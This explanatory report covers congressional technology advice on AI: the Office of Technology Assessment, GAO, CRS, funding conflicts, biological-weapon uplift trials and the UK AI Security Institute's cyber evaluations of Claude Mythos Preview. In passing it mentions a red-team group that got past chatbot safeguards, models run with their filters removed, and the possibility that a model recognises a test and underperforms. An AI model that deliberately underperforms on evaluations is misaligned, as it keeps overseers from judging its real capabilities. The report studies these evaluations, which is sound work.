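OTA's second director, Russell Peterson, wanted to choose its subjects himself. According to the encyclopedia entry *Office of Technology Assessment*, the board resented this and he lasted barely a year. His successor, John Gibbons, kept the board happy by going back to answering committees' requests. But Congress had set OTA up to give early warning, and an office that only answers requests may miss a danger nobody has asked about.

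The Office of Technology Assessment produced about 750 assessments, background papers and other documents. Its funding peaked at $21.3 million in 1995, or about $33.4 million in 2019 prices, and Congress capped its permanent staff at 143.

### Why Congress closed it

Republicans won both houses in 1994 on a promise of smaller government. *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress* quotes a Senate Republican committee's view that the Congressional Research Service (CRS) could probably take over many of the duties of the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). Ron Packard, who chaired the House subcommittee in charge of OTA's budget, agreed that OTA had done a good job but said that other agencies did the same work. Senator Daniel Inouye replied that the General Accounting Office, now the Government Accountability Office (GAO), employed auditors rather than scientists, and that CRS was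 busy answering members' questions. A proposal to move most of OTA's analysts to CRS for $15 million failed, and OTA closed on 29 September 1995.

Duplication was the main argument in the debate, but people were also annoyed that OTA's reports could take 18 months or more. Robert Walker, a former chairman of the House science committee, said they often arrived well after Congress had decided. Defenders point out that OTA also gave briefings and testimony while studies were under way. Representative Rush Holt, a physicist, said in 2006 that many of the reports were still useful. Delay would be a bigger problem with AI, because a frontier model would probably be replaced before an 18-month study of it was finished.

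The more damaging charge was bias. In 1984 OTA published a study of President Reagan's planned shield against ballistic missiles, written by Ashton Carter, later defence secretary. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, accused OTA of trying to discredit the plan, and experts from the missile-defence programme and from Los Alamos National Laboratory disputed the study's accuracy. Gibbons asked three analysts to review the study, and they told him not to withdraw it. Heritage replied that the three were unsympathetic to missile defence.

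Members therefore had two sets of qualified experts, each with a reason to favour one answer. A board with equal numbers from each party couldn't tell them which set was right. Holt said in 2016 that OTA had seen that the technology wouldn't work as claimed. The United States never built the shield Reagan described, which fits OTA's doubts, although the end of the Cold War also removed much of the reason to build it.

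Equal seats on the board didn't give the parties equal use of the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). Committee chairs come from the majority party, and Democrats controlled the House until OTA's last year, so they probably asked for most of its studies, even if every study was fair. The Heritage Foundation thought OTA's quality controls were as careful as those of its sister agencies, so Republicans could distrust the office without thinking its analysts incompetent.

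The Harvard Ash Center's *Science, Technology, and Democracy* (2024) praises the advice of the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) as authoritative and nonpartisan, and proposes a successor. Congress never repealed the 1972 law that created OTA, so it could reopen the office by funding it and appointing a new board. The House voted $6 million for this in 2019, but the final budget left it out.

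The old law would only partly suit AI. It lets OTA's board subpoena documents, which might include a company's unpublished test results, but bars OTA from operating laboratories or test facilities. A revived OTA would have to hire someone else to test a frontier model unless Congress changed the law.

### The agencies that remain

GAO, which audits federal programmes for Congress, is the closest to a successor. It produced a trial technology assessment of biometric border checks in 2002 and set up a Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics team in 2019. The team had 49 analysts when GAO announced plans to expand it to 140. It has since grown to more than 100 full-time-equivalent staff, according to *Recommendations to Strengthen GAO's Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics Program* by the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. GAO's *Science and Technology* (2025) lists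 32 technology assessments, 53 two-page explainers and, in 2024 alone, more than 90 technical consultations with Congress.

*Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (Brown, 2026) lists 44 assessments that GAO has finished or begun since 2019. Eight have AI in their titles, on subjects such as drug development, medical diagnosis and the data companies use to train models. None of those titles concerns biological weapons or the loss of control that Coxon and Hubinger warned about, though GAO's assessment of generative AI's effects on people could address some of these risks. GAO spends at least 95% of its resources on requests and legal mandates from Congress, so its subjects mostly reflect what members have asked for.

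GAO as a whole received $811.9 million from Congress in fiscal year 2026, the same as the year before, and its staff fell from 3,556 to 3,353 full-time equivalents. *Cuts to GAO, Library of Congress underscore the need*, from the Center for Study of Responsive Law, an advocacy group that wants OTA back, had warned that proposed cuts put about 2,200 GAO jobs at risk and could end the agency's technology assessments. Congress didn't adopt those cuts.

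Dodaro (2025), then the head of GAO, told senators that demand for its science work was growing. He was asking them for money, but the number of consultations gives his claim some support. GAO and CRS depend on a yearly spending bill, and the vote on it can be close. The House committee approved the bill for 2027 by 34 votes to 28, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Branch*.

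The Congressional Research Service (CRS) answers members' questions faster than the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) did, but in less depth, according to *The OTA Legacy*. OTA published that report itself, so it was hardly a neutral judge. CRS is part of the Library of Congress, whose staff has fallen from over 5,000 in the early 1990s to about 3,100 (Newlen 2026).

CRS's independence from the president is also less certain than it was. President Trump fired the Librarian of Congress, Carla Hayden, in 2025. Roll Call's *Library of Congress stares down a proposed budget cut* (2025) quotes the view that Republicans in Congress didn't want a public fight with him over who controls the library and CRS. Members who wanted CRS to check the administration's AI claims would need to know that the administration couldn't pressure its analysts.

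Congress can also commission studies from the National Academies, nonprofit bodies of distinguished scientists, the first of which it chartered in 1863. The engineer Jon Peha argued in 2006 that their panels generally try to agree on what Congress should do, whereas many members want to see the options, with the advantages and drawbacks of each. A panel on AI catastrophe whose members disagreed as much as the respondents to Field's survey might struggle to agree on anything specific.

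### Advisers whom someone else pays

Outside organisations also lend Congress technical staff. The American Association for the Advancement of Science has run congressional fellowships since 1973, and TechCongress has placed technologists in members' offices since 2016. These fellows work for a member or a committee, but scientific societies or foundations usually fund them. An office with a small budget gets an expert for little or nothing, and the funders have some say over which kinds of expert are available.

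The most disputed AI fellowships came from the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Politico reported in October 2023 that Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that also funds many AI safety groups, was paying through Horizon for AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Critics feared that the fellows would push Congress to focus on remote catastrophes and adopt rules that suited the leading AI companies.

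Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, has ties to Anthropic. Open Philanthropy's main funders are Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Moskovitz invested in Anthropic in 2021. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and later went to work at Anthropic, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei.

Horizon says it takes no policy positions and that its fellows answer to the offices where they work. Moskovitz has moved his Anthropic stake into a nonprofit vehicle, so he should no longer profit from it personally. However, a charity that holds Anthropic shares still has more to give away when their price rises.

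These ties are a good reason to ask questions, but they don't show that anyone changed a conclusion. To show that, an official would need evidence such as a draft that changed after a funder objected, or fellows whose advice differed from that of similar experts with other funding. Open Philanthropy was worried about AI before Anthropic existed, and it could choose to fund groups that already shared its worries.

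Funding can change what Congress hears without changing anyone's opinion. Ten groups that warn of the same danger may all be sincere, but they aren't independent sources if one funder picked them because they agreed.

Technology companies can influence research in the same way. Tran and colleagues review work arguing that AI firms, like tobacco companies before them, fund academic research and sponsor academic events, and that they control much of the data and computing power researchers need. A professor who needs a company's computers to study its models may avoid some questions, even while answering others honestly. A comparison of researchers' conclusions by sponsor, like the one in Goldman's cancer-drug example, would be stronger evidence of bias.

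It can also be hard to tell which way a think tank's funding might bias it. The Center for a New American Security, which writes about AI and defence, has listed both Open Philanthropy and large technology companies among its donors. A reader trying to correct for bias wouldn't know whether to assume its conclusions overstate the threat from AI or understate it.

Political spending is easier to interpret, because the donors say what they want. In August 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others launched Leading the Future, a campaign group that opposes strict state rules on AI, with more than $100 million. That is nearly five times what the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) received in its best-funded year, without adjusting for inflation. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates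 who want AI safeguards. Both sides are openly trying to change who sits in Congress. But a winner who votes as a donor hoped may already have held that view, so even this spending doesn't prove that anyone changed their mind.

### What companies and their critics put in writing

Lobbying mostly happens in private, but anyone can read the public comments that companies, universities and advocacy groups submit on proposed federal rules. These comments go to agencies rather than Congress, and they show what evidence the organizations offer when others can check it.

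Tran and colleagues searched the federal government's official journal for terms such as "large language model". From 208 results they kept 40 dockets (the files for individual rules or requests for information) from ten agencies. Each docket was strongly related to AI and had led to a government response, such as guidance or a report. The dockets held 13,698 comments. The team dropped 10,452 that were shorter than two pages, most of them from individuals, along with unreadable files and copies of mass-campaign letters, and analysed the remaining 2,664.

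A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then extracted each citation and the sentence around it. To check it, the researchers marked up 101 comments by hand. 80% to 82% of the model's extractions matched theirs, and it found 81% to 90% of what they had marked, depending on the kind of citation. Rules and a second model sorted the sources by type. The researchers checked 623 of the second model's classifications and found that 620 were correct. The extraction errors are large enough to affect totals, but they would distort the comparison between groups only if the model missed more citations from some groups than from others.

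The table shows how many citations each group made, as a multiple of the number businesses made in comments of the same length. An asterisk marks a difference that could be due to chance.

| Commenters | Research articles | Government sources | Legal sources | Websites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universities | 8.2 | 1.6* | 1.2* | 1.5* |
| Government bodies | 5.6 | 3.4 | 2.8* | 1.6* |
| Civil society groups | 3.4 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
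| Trade associations | 1.1* | 2.3 | 3.3 | 1.7 |

Tran and colleagues say in their summary that universities, government bodies and civil society groups supplied significantly more research and legal sources than businesses. The difference in research sources is reliable for all three groups, but the difference in legal sources is reliable only for civil society groups and for trade associations, which usually represent businesses. Companies may be leaving legal arguments to their associations, in which case their own comments understate how much evidence industry supplies. The model used for these comparisons is also listed with 26 dockets rather than 40.

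The paper describes the cited research as split nearly evenly between preprints and peer-reviewed articles, but preprints made up closer to two-fifths. No type of commenter used preprints reliably more than the others. Of the 921 distinct preprints, 401 later appeared in a peer-reviewed publication, and others may still do so because many were recent.

More than half of the 779 commenters in that analysis cited their own work at least once, although 38 of them produced most of the self-citations. When businesses cited their own research papers, 64% of those papers were preprints, compared with 38.5% for universities. The business figure comes from only 117 papers, and the researchers present it as something to study further.

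Tran and colleagues conclude that civil society groups acted as honest brokers and businesses as issue advocates, but they didn't record which policy options each comment supported, so their data can't establish this. A campaign group could cite fifty papers that all support the ban it wants, and a company could fairly describe three ways to write a rule without citing anything.

The study also can't show who influenced the rules. Many of the dockets never led to a regulation, and the study didn't examine what point commenters were making with each citation. It cites a study of 854 federal rules in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to public comments came with no change to the binding text. Other research it reviews finds that businesses have disproportionate influence on final rules. Companies may cite less because they don't need to persuade agencies in writing.

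### Two parties, two sets of studies

Even with an excellent supply of research, the two parties in Congress might use different parts of it. Furnas, LaPira and Wang's *Partisan disparities in the use of science in policy* examined 49,345 congressional committee documents and 191,118 documents from 121 think tanks with a clear ideological leaning. Of the scientific papers cited in these documents, only 5% to 6% were cited by both sides.

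That figure is low partly because many papers were cited only once, so both parties could not have cited them. Furnas and colleagues would have expected about 12% to 13% if party had made no difference. Among papers cited at least twice in committee documents, both parties had cited 31.1%, about half the expected 58.7%.

Some of the gap arises because the parties hold hearings on different subjects, but it persists when both sides write about the same one. A left-leaning and a right-leaning think tank each published a paper on the minimum wage. The left-leaning paper mostly cited research on who gains from an increase, while the right-leaning paper mostly cited research on lost jobs. Together they cited 62 studies, only one of which appeared in both. Each paper might have described its studies accurately and still given a legislator only half of the evidence she needed.

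In computer science, the field that matters most for AI, the overlap between the research cited by Democrats and Republicans was only 20% to 25% of what would be expected if party made no difference, compared with about half in economics and energy (Furnas and Wang, 2026, *Bipartisan-cited science is rare, unevenly distributed, and disproportionately influential*). The study didn't look at AI separately, so the overlap could be higher or lower for research on the dangers of frontier models.

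The first study also found that committees under Democratic control were nearly 1.8 times as likely to cite science as those under Republican control, and that left-leaning think tanks were more than five times as likely to do so as right-leaning ones. The study's funders included Data for Progress, a progressive think tank. This doesn't show that the funder affected the result, though a Republican might reasonably be suspicious because the result favours Democrats. The researchers have published their data and code, so a sceptic can rerun the analysis.

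Furnas and colleagues also surveyed about 3,500 people who work in or around policy, including congressional staff, lobbyists and officials. Among Democrats, 61.2% rated the National Academies "very trustworthy" on public policy, compared with 22.8% of Republicans. If Congress asked the Academies whether an AI threat was real, far fewer Republicans than Democrats might accept even a careful answer.

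## Biological weapons: a warning tested by experiment

On 25 July 2023 Dario Amodei told a Senate subcommittee that AI might soon help many more people carry out large biological attacks. Unlike many warnings about AI, this one had a date and was partly testable. Over the next three years several teams tested part of it by giving volunteers an AI model and seeing what they managed to do with it.

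### What Amodei told the Senate

Amodei (2023) wrote in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* that some steps in making a biological weapon need specialist knowledge that can't be found on Google or in textbooks. In a six-month study, Anthropic and outside biosecurity experts found that AI models at the time could help with some of these steps, but "incompletely and unreliably". If progress continued at the same pace and companies added no safeguards, Amodei saw a substantial risk that AI would supply all the missing knowledge within two to three years (by July 2025 to July 2026).

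He gave the senators no test questions, scores or names of experts. He offered any senator a private briefing and said that officials Anthropic had already briefed found the results disquieting. The secrecy was reasonable, since a full account might have helped an attacker. But the officials' concern added little independent support, because they had all looked at Anthropic's study. The other two witnesses, Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio, were computer scientists (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*), so the senators had no biosecurity specialist on the panel to ask.

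Senators of both parties were alarmed, according to TRT World's *US senators alarmed over bioweapons risk by AI* (2023). Three months later, President Biden ordered companies to test whether their most advanced models could help with biological and nuclear weapons and to report the results to the government, though not to the public. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Amodei warned that AI would supply missing knowledge and that this could greatly widen the range of people able to carry out an attack. The second claim doesn't follow from the first if would-be attackers also lack practical skills, equipment or materials. As with his botnet prediction of 2026, he could credit safeguards if no attack came, which makes the warning hard to test. Researchers can partly address this by testing models with the safeguards switched off.

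### Why both groups need the internet

The important measure is uplift, the improvement AI gives a person at a task over what they could do with other tools. A chatbot that recites a dangerous passage from a textbook gives no uplift to someone who already has the textbook, even if the output looks alarming. A fair trial therefore gives every participant internet access and only some of them the AI. Otherwise, the measured uplift would include help that participants could have found through Google.

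Marginal risk is the danger a model adds to what already exists. It depends on uplift, but also on how many people want to attack, whether they can get materials and whether the police catch them first. Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024), in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, found only 36 biological attacks among 209,706 terrorist attacks over about 50 years. The median death toll of those 36 was zero. Even if AI doubled an attacker's chance of success, most attacks might still fail, but a single success with a contagious disease could kill more people than all 36 did.

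In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters estimated that the chance of a human-caused outbreak would be twice as high if a future laboratory trial found that AI made novices five times as successful. This is only their judgment, but it shows why an official shouldn't assume that a fivefold uplift means a fivefold increase in risk.

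### Two small trials in January 2024

Mouton and his colleagues at RAND, a nonprofit research institute, asked twelve three-person teams to each plan a biological attack in one of four scenarios, such as a doomsday cult seeking global catastrophe. For each scenario, one team had only the internet and two teams also had a chatbot. The researchers used two chatbots from summer 2023 but did not name them. Each team had seven weeks, and each member could spend up to 80 hours. Eight specialists in biology and security scored each plan from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless).

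Plans scored an average of 3.52 without AI and 3.30 with it. Chance could easily explain the difference, since a gap at least that large would turn up about 64% of the time if AI had no effect. None of the plans was good enough to support an effective attack.

But with only four teams in the comparison group, Mouton and colleagues could have detected only a very large effect. The chatbots also refused many questions, and one team gave up and went back to Google. Who was on a team seemed to matter more than whether it had AI. An extra team, skilled at getting past safeguards, wrote the best plan, which the researchers credited to its careful reading of scientific papers. That team's plan also didn't go through the final round of discussion, which had lowered the other teams' scores by more than half a point on average.

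A larger trial appeared the same month in OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024). OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 people who had taken at least one university biology course. Everyone could use the internet, and half of each group could also use GPT-4. The biologists with GPT-4 had a special version that didn't refuse dangerous questions. They scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy on a ten-point scale than the biologists without it, and the students with GPT-4 scored 0.25 points higher than the students without it.

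OpenAI described this as at most a mild uplift and said that it wasn't statistically significant. It had used a stricter threshold for significance, as researchers often do when they make many comparisons, because some will show large differences by luck. OpenAI said in a footnote that the difference in accuracy would have been significant if it had tested only total accuracy.

Critics objected to the correction, as Walsh (2024) reported in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Their objection was reasonable because the correction reduces false alarms but increases misses, and OpenAI itself wrote that misses could be much more harmful when testing for dangerous abilities. OpenAI did publish enough detail for readers to see the problem, while the Senate received less in 2023.

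Nobody in either trial built anything. Walsh thought RAND went too far in announcing that language models don't increase the risk of an attack, because it had studied only planning. He also saw a dilemma in who should run such trials, since a company testing its own model has a conflict of interest, but outsiders may not get a version without safeguards. RAND's teams spent part of their time arguing with chatbots that wouldn't answer, a problem OpenAI could avoid by giving its biologists a model without those safeguards.

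### Models that outscore virologists

By 2025 AI models had become much better at answering biology questions. One of the hardest sets of questions is the Virology Capabilities Test, which Götting and colleagues published that year. According to METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests frontier models, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in the virologists' own specialities. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) reports that leading models scored about 52% on a version of the test, compared with about 22% for experts.

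These results are good evidence for Amodei's claim about knowledge, but much weaker evidence that a model could enable an amateur to do a virologist's work. An expert wrote each question in technical language and included the relevant details. An amateur would have to work out what to ask, notice when an answer is wrong and carry out the instructions by hand. The test also compares a model with people, whereas measuring uplift requires comparing people who have the model with people who don't.

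*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared novices who had AI with novices who had only the internet, on eight sets of biology tasks done at a computer. Ten people from fields such as philosophy and English answered written questions over two months, and 47 with technical backgrounds attempted programming tasks, usually one each. The novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate, according to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field.

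That is a large uplift, though measured in few people. It is also unsurprising when models already answer such questions well, because a novice can get a good score by copying out a good answer, which isn't possible with a laboratory result. The novices with AI still did worse than the models alone, so they sometimes spoiled the answers or failed to get them.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Earlier laboratory studies had involved ten people or fewer, or lasted only a short time. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked alone on five tasks. Together the tasks simulated building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use only the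 internet. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions in an equipped laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025.

The AI group could use the best models that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI then offered, without the filters that normally catch dangerous requests. The staff who judged the samples didn't know which group had produced them. The team registered its main measure of success before the trial, so it couldn't choose a more flattering one later.

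That measure was completing the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed them, as did five of the 76 without AI (6.6%).

Other results favoured the AI group, which had the higher success rate in four of the five tasks. The largest gap was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also finished that task about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the AI group had the higher completion rate in 21 of them.

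After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers pooled the results from all five tasks. They estimated that AI made a novice 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. So AI might have made novices somewhat less likely to succeed, or more than twice as likely, though the researchers put the probability that it helped at 86%. This estimate deserves less weight than the main result because researchers who choose an analysis after seeing the data have more chances to find a pattern.

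Participants in both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, above any single AI model. Between weeks two and eight, people with AI came to think it was helping them less, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped. People who used the AI more didn't do better at growing cells. Models often gave wrong answers on the task that needed the most precise design work, and novices couldn't easily tell that the answers were wrong.

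The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that leading AI companies set up, helped pay for the trial and had a seat on its advisory board. Funders advised on the design but had no authority over it. AI companies would probably welcome a reassuring result, but a funder would have had trouble skewing this one, because the judges didn't know who had used AI and the team had chosen its main measure in advance.

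### Why four successes against five settle little

The result looks like a firm no until one sees what the researchers had planned for.

| Share of novices finishing the core tasks | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' assumption when choosing the trial's size | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Average forecast by experts and skilled forecasters | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Result | 5.2% | 6.6% |

Everyone had overestimated how well novices would do, with or without AI. So few people succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect if AI doubled the odds of finishing.

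Suppose an official had thought it equally likely that AI doubled a novice's odds and that it made no difference. A result of four successes against five is about 0.4 times as likely under the first assumption as under the second, so her estimate that AI doubles the odds should fall from 50% to about 30%. She would be unwise to treat a 30% chance as zero. The trial is much better evidence against a very large effect, such as a tenfold increase.

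The trial also differed from an attack in ways that could make success either more or less likely. The laboratory was ready, the materials were there, and the tasks were separate and sometimes simpler than the real ones, so success in the trial wouldn't mean success outside it. But participants couldn't study at home, had only four hours of training in using AI, and were paid volunteers. In the AI group, 40% never showed the model a picture of their work.

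In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, also published by RAND, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that people rely too much on the need for hands-on skill as a barrier to biological weapons. They describe a Norwegian ultranationalist who taught himself difficult chemistry and built a bomb. Making a bomb is different from making a virus, and one case can't show how often people succeed, but it is a fair reason not to judge a fanatic by the average volunteer. Nine of the 153 novices finished the core tasks in eight weeks, five of them without AI, so some beginners can do them if they have a working laboratory.

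Complete beginners may also be the wrong people to study. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with some university biology could gain more from AI than novices, because they ask better questions and can judge the answers. In OpenAI's 2024 test, biologists gained more than students, though the biologists had the version of GPT-4 that didn't refuse requests. Hong's trial excluded anyone with more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience, so it didn't measure how much AI helps more experienced people.

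### Developers who could not rule it out

Several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because their own tests couldn't rule out meaningful help to novices making biological weapons, according to the International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The laboratory trial doesn't contradict those decisions. The companies asked whether they could show that a model was safe, while Hong's team asked whether it could show that AI helped, and the evidence is thin enough that the answer to both can be no.

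The safeguards also had small enough downsides to justify using them on weak evidence. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* describes suspending accounts, telling the police in the worst cases and paying experts to try to break the company's defences. If the threat is not real, the main losses are some money and the time of legitimate biologists whose questions the filters block.

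Each company sets its own thresholds, the levels of model ability at which it promises stronger protection. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* compares what developers reported about their 2026 models. OpenAI continued to treat its models as "High" risk in biology while calling the uplift "modest". Anthropic kept its models under the protections for its first chemical and biological threshold. It said that ruling out the second threshold, which concerns novel weapons, had become "less clear" for one model. It judged that another model hadn't crossed that threshold, and reported that no single plan both showed high uplift and was likely to succeed.

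A legislator can't do much with "modest" or "less clear" unless she can find out what the testers saw. Companies have reason to withhold the details, as OpenAI did with most of its tasks and scoring guides in 2024, but they may withhold more than they need to. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, cite a review in which none of the developers' reports checked met all the standard criteria for describing chemical and biological tests. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* adds that a model may recognise a test and perform worse on it, so even a complete report could understate what the model can do.

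Gupta and most of his colleagues worked at Amazon, and their trial shows that impressive answers can be misleading. People with only a little relevant education planned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. One group had a model from the start, a second used it on another day to improve plans they had made without it, and a third never had it. Specialists rated the plans without knowing who had used AI. Plans made with the model sometimes contained instructions as good as an expert's, but Gupta and colleagues confirmed that it gave material help only with radiological weapons. For chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, the model didn't demonstrably improve on what people could do with public tools.

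The *Beam Model Technical Report*, published in November 2026 by Reflection, another AI developer, described a planning trial with a different comparison. The trial tested whether a novice could better plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus with Reflection's new model, Beam, than with Kimi K3, a rival model that anyone can download. It was too small to give a statistically significant answer, and nobody tried the plans in a laboratory.

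Comparing a model with its rivals makes sense for a company deciding whether its own release adds to the danger, but it could keep a government from noticing how much the danger has grown. If each new model is only slightly more helpful than the last, every release may pass, even as attackers gain access to far more help than the internet alone offered in 2023. Officials would need someone to keep comparing models with the internet alone as well.

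### Reasonable conclusions in 2023, 2024 and 2026

In 2023 a senator had a serious warning from Amodei, who had a stake in the subject, and she couldn't inspect his evidence. She had good reason to support independent testing and to accept the private briefing, preferably bringing a biosecurity specialist who didn't work for Anthropic. Amodei himself had asked for mandatory tests and suggested that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, oversee them. His testimony alone was not enough to justify stopping companies from releasing models.

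The results that RAND and OpenAI had reported by early 2024 did not prove Amodei wrong. They had tested models from 2023, which he had already called unreliable, and his forecast was about models two or three years later. A careful legislator could have concluded that the chatbots of the day gave people little help with planning an attack, and that nobody yet knew whether they helped in a laboratory.

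The deadline had passed by the end of 2026. Amodei was largely right about knowledge, at least the kind researchers can measure with written questions. His larger claim, that AI could greatly widen the range of people able to attack, remains unproven. Hong's trial, held almost exactly two years after Amodei's testimony, found at most modest help for novices, but it couldn't test the models released in the third year. The lack of a known AI-assisted biological attack is weak evidence either way, because biological attacks were already so rare before AI.

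Legislators could support measures that would be useful even if AI gave attackers no help. OpenAI concluded in 2024 that a lack of laboratory access and expertise was more likely to stop attackers than a lack of information. Tighter checks on buyers of dangerous materials, for example, would make attacks harder whether or not the attackers used a chatbot.

She could also pay for a better trial. Reflection says its laboratory trials of more capable models are at an early stage, but people will ask who checked a developer's trial of its own models. At the success rates Hong's team saw, a trial would need more than 600 novices, about four times as many as theirs, to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. If researchers counted the smaller steps people complete, as Hong's team also did, they could get a useful answer with fewer novices.

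## Claude Mythos Preview: a company's claim checked by a government institute

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that could continue a piece of text in passable English. The company feared that people would use it to write misleading news, impersonate others online and produce spam, so at first it released only a small version. It released larger versions over the next nine months. When it released the full model in November, it said that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

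Critics still cite GPT-2 as the harmless program that a company called too dangerous to release. They have a point, because GPT-2 tended to drift off topic after a few paragraphs, and two graduate students had built their own copy by August without any visible harm. But OpenAI had presented the delay as an experiment, and misuse is hard to spot because a good fake looks like ordinary writing. OpenAI overestimated the danger from GPT-2 itself but was right about where the technology was heading, since people now use much better models to write spam and fake news. Its mistake made researchers wait a few months.

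### What Anthropic claimed

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it didn't plan to make generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. In a few weeks it had found thousands of flaws that the software's developers didn't know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for strong security.

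Anthropic expected other models to reach this level soon, perhaps in the hands of people who wouldn't use them safely. So it gave Mythos to 11 partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software, so they could fix flaws before attackers found them. It offered them up to $100 million of free use. Anthropic hoped to sell models of this class more widely once it had safeguards to block the most dangerous requests. In October it opened a vetting scheme with three levels of access for security professionals.

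This was better evidence than Amodei had given the Senate about biological weapons in 2023. Anthropic described some of the flaws after the software's maintainers had fixed them, so the maintainers could say whether they were real. For many of the others, it published cryptographic hashes, a sort of digital fingerprint, which would let it prove later that it had known the details in April. Outsiders still couldn't check how many of the thousands of flaws were serious, or how much help the model had needed. The partners' praise was weaker evidence, because they were getting free use of the model, and two of them, Amazon and Google, had invested billions of dollars in Anthropic.

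### The sceptics reply

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued in *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown* that Anthropic had made the test easier than real life by switching off an important protection in the target software. He added that models anyone can download could already do a fair amount of what Mythos did, at least in a simplified setting, and that Mythos was only incrementally better than its recent predecessors. Marcus felt that, to some degree, "we were played", but he accepted Mythos as a proof of concept and thought it showed a need for better regulation and technical defences.

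In *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport also saw steady progress rather than a leap. Mythos had scored 83.1% on a well-known cybersecurity benchmark, compared with 66.6% for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best. The same scores also mean that Mythos failed about half as often as Opus 4.6. An official can't determine from either comparison how much more damage an attacker could do.

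Security researcher Bruce Schneier went further in *Claude Mythos Is Mostly “Marketing Hype”*, saying that many smaller models were just as capable. If he was right, Anthropic's restrictions achieved little, and the public was in more danger than Anthropic had suggested, because nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded. Officials would therefore have been wrong to find his claim of "hype" reassuring.

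### A simulated company with nobody on guard

Governments wanted an independent check, according to the law firm Stephenson Harwood's *That Mythos moment*. Anthropic had given early access to the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. AISI has tested AI models' hacking skills since 2023, so it could compare Mythos with earlier models on the same tests. It examined the model itself rather than Anthropic's account.

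AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* appeared about a week after the announcement. Mythos solved 73% of a set of expert-level security puzzles. Before April 2025, no model could solve any of them. On easier puzzles, Mythos did about as well as other recent models, as UC Today's *Is Claude Mythos All It's Hyped Up to Be?* pointed out. But easy puzzles do little to distinguish models that all score highly on them.

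Each puzzle tests one skill, but a real intruder has to combine many. AISI had therefore built a simulated company network and divided an attack on it into 32 steps, ending with control of the whole network. It estimated that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. It couldn't finish a second simulated attack, on an industrial site.

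A newer version of Mythos did better in May. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) quotes AISI's report that the newer version finished the company network in six of ten attempts and the industrial site in three of ten. By then OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had also finished the company network, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, so the improvement wasn't confined to Anthropic.

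Ten attempts are too few to measure a success rate precisely. With three completions in ten, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The rise from three to six could also be luck, since two equally good models would show a gap that large more than a third of the time. The newer version also completed the industrial site, which is better evidence of progress because no model had done so before.

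The biggest difference from real life was that nobody was defending the network. Many companies have staff or software that watch for intruders and can shut them out, but in AISI's simulation a model could set off any number of alarms without consequences. The test also began with the model already inside the network, and AISI had planted a route through it.

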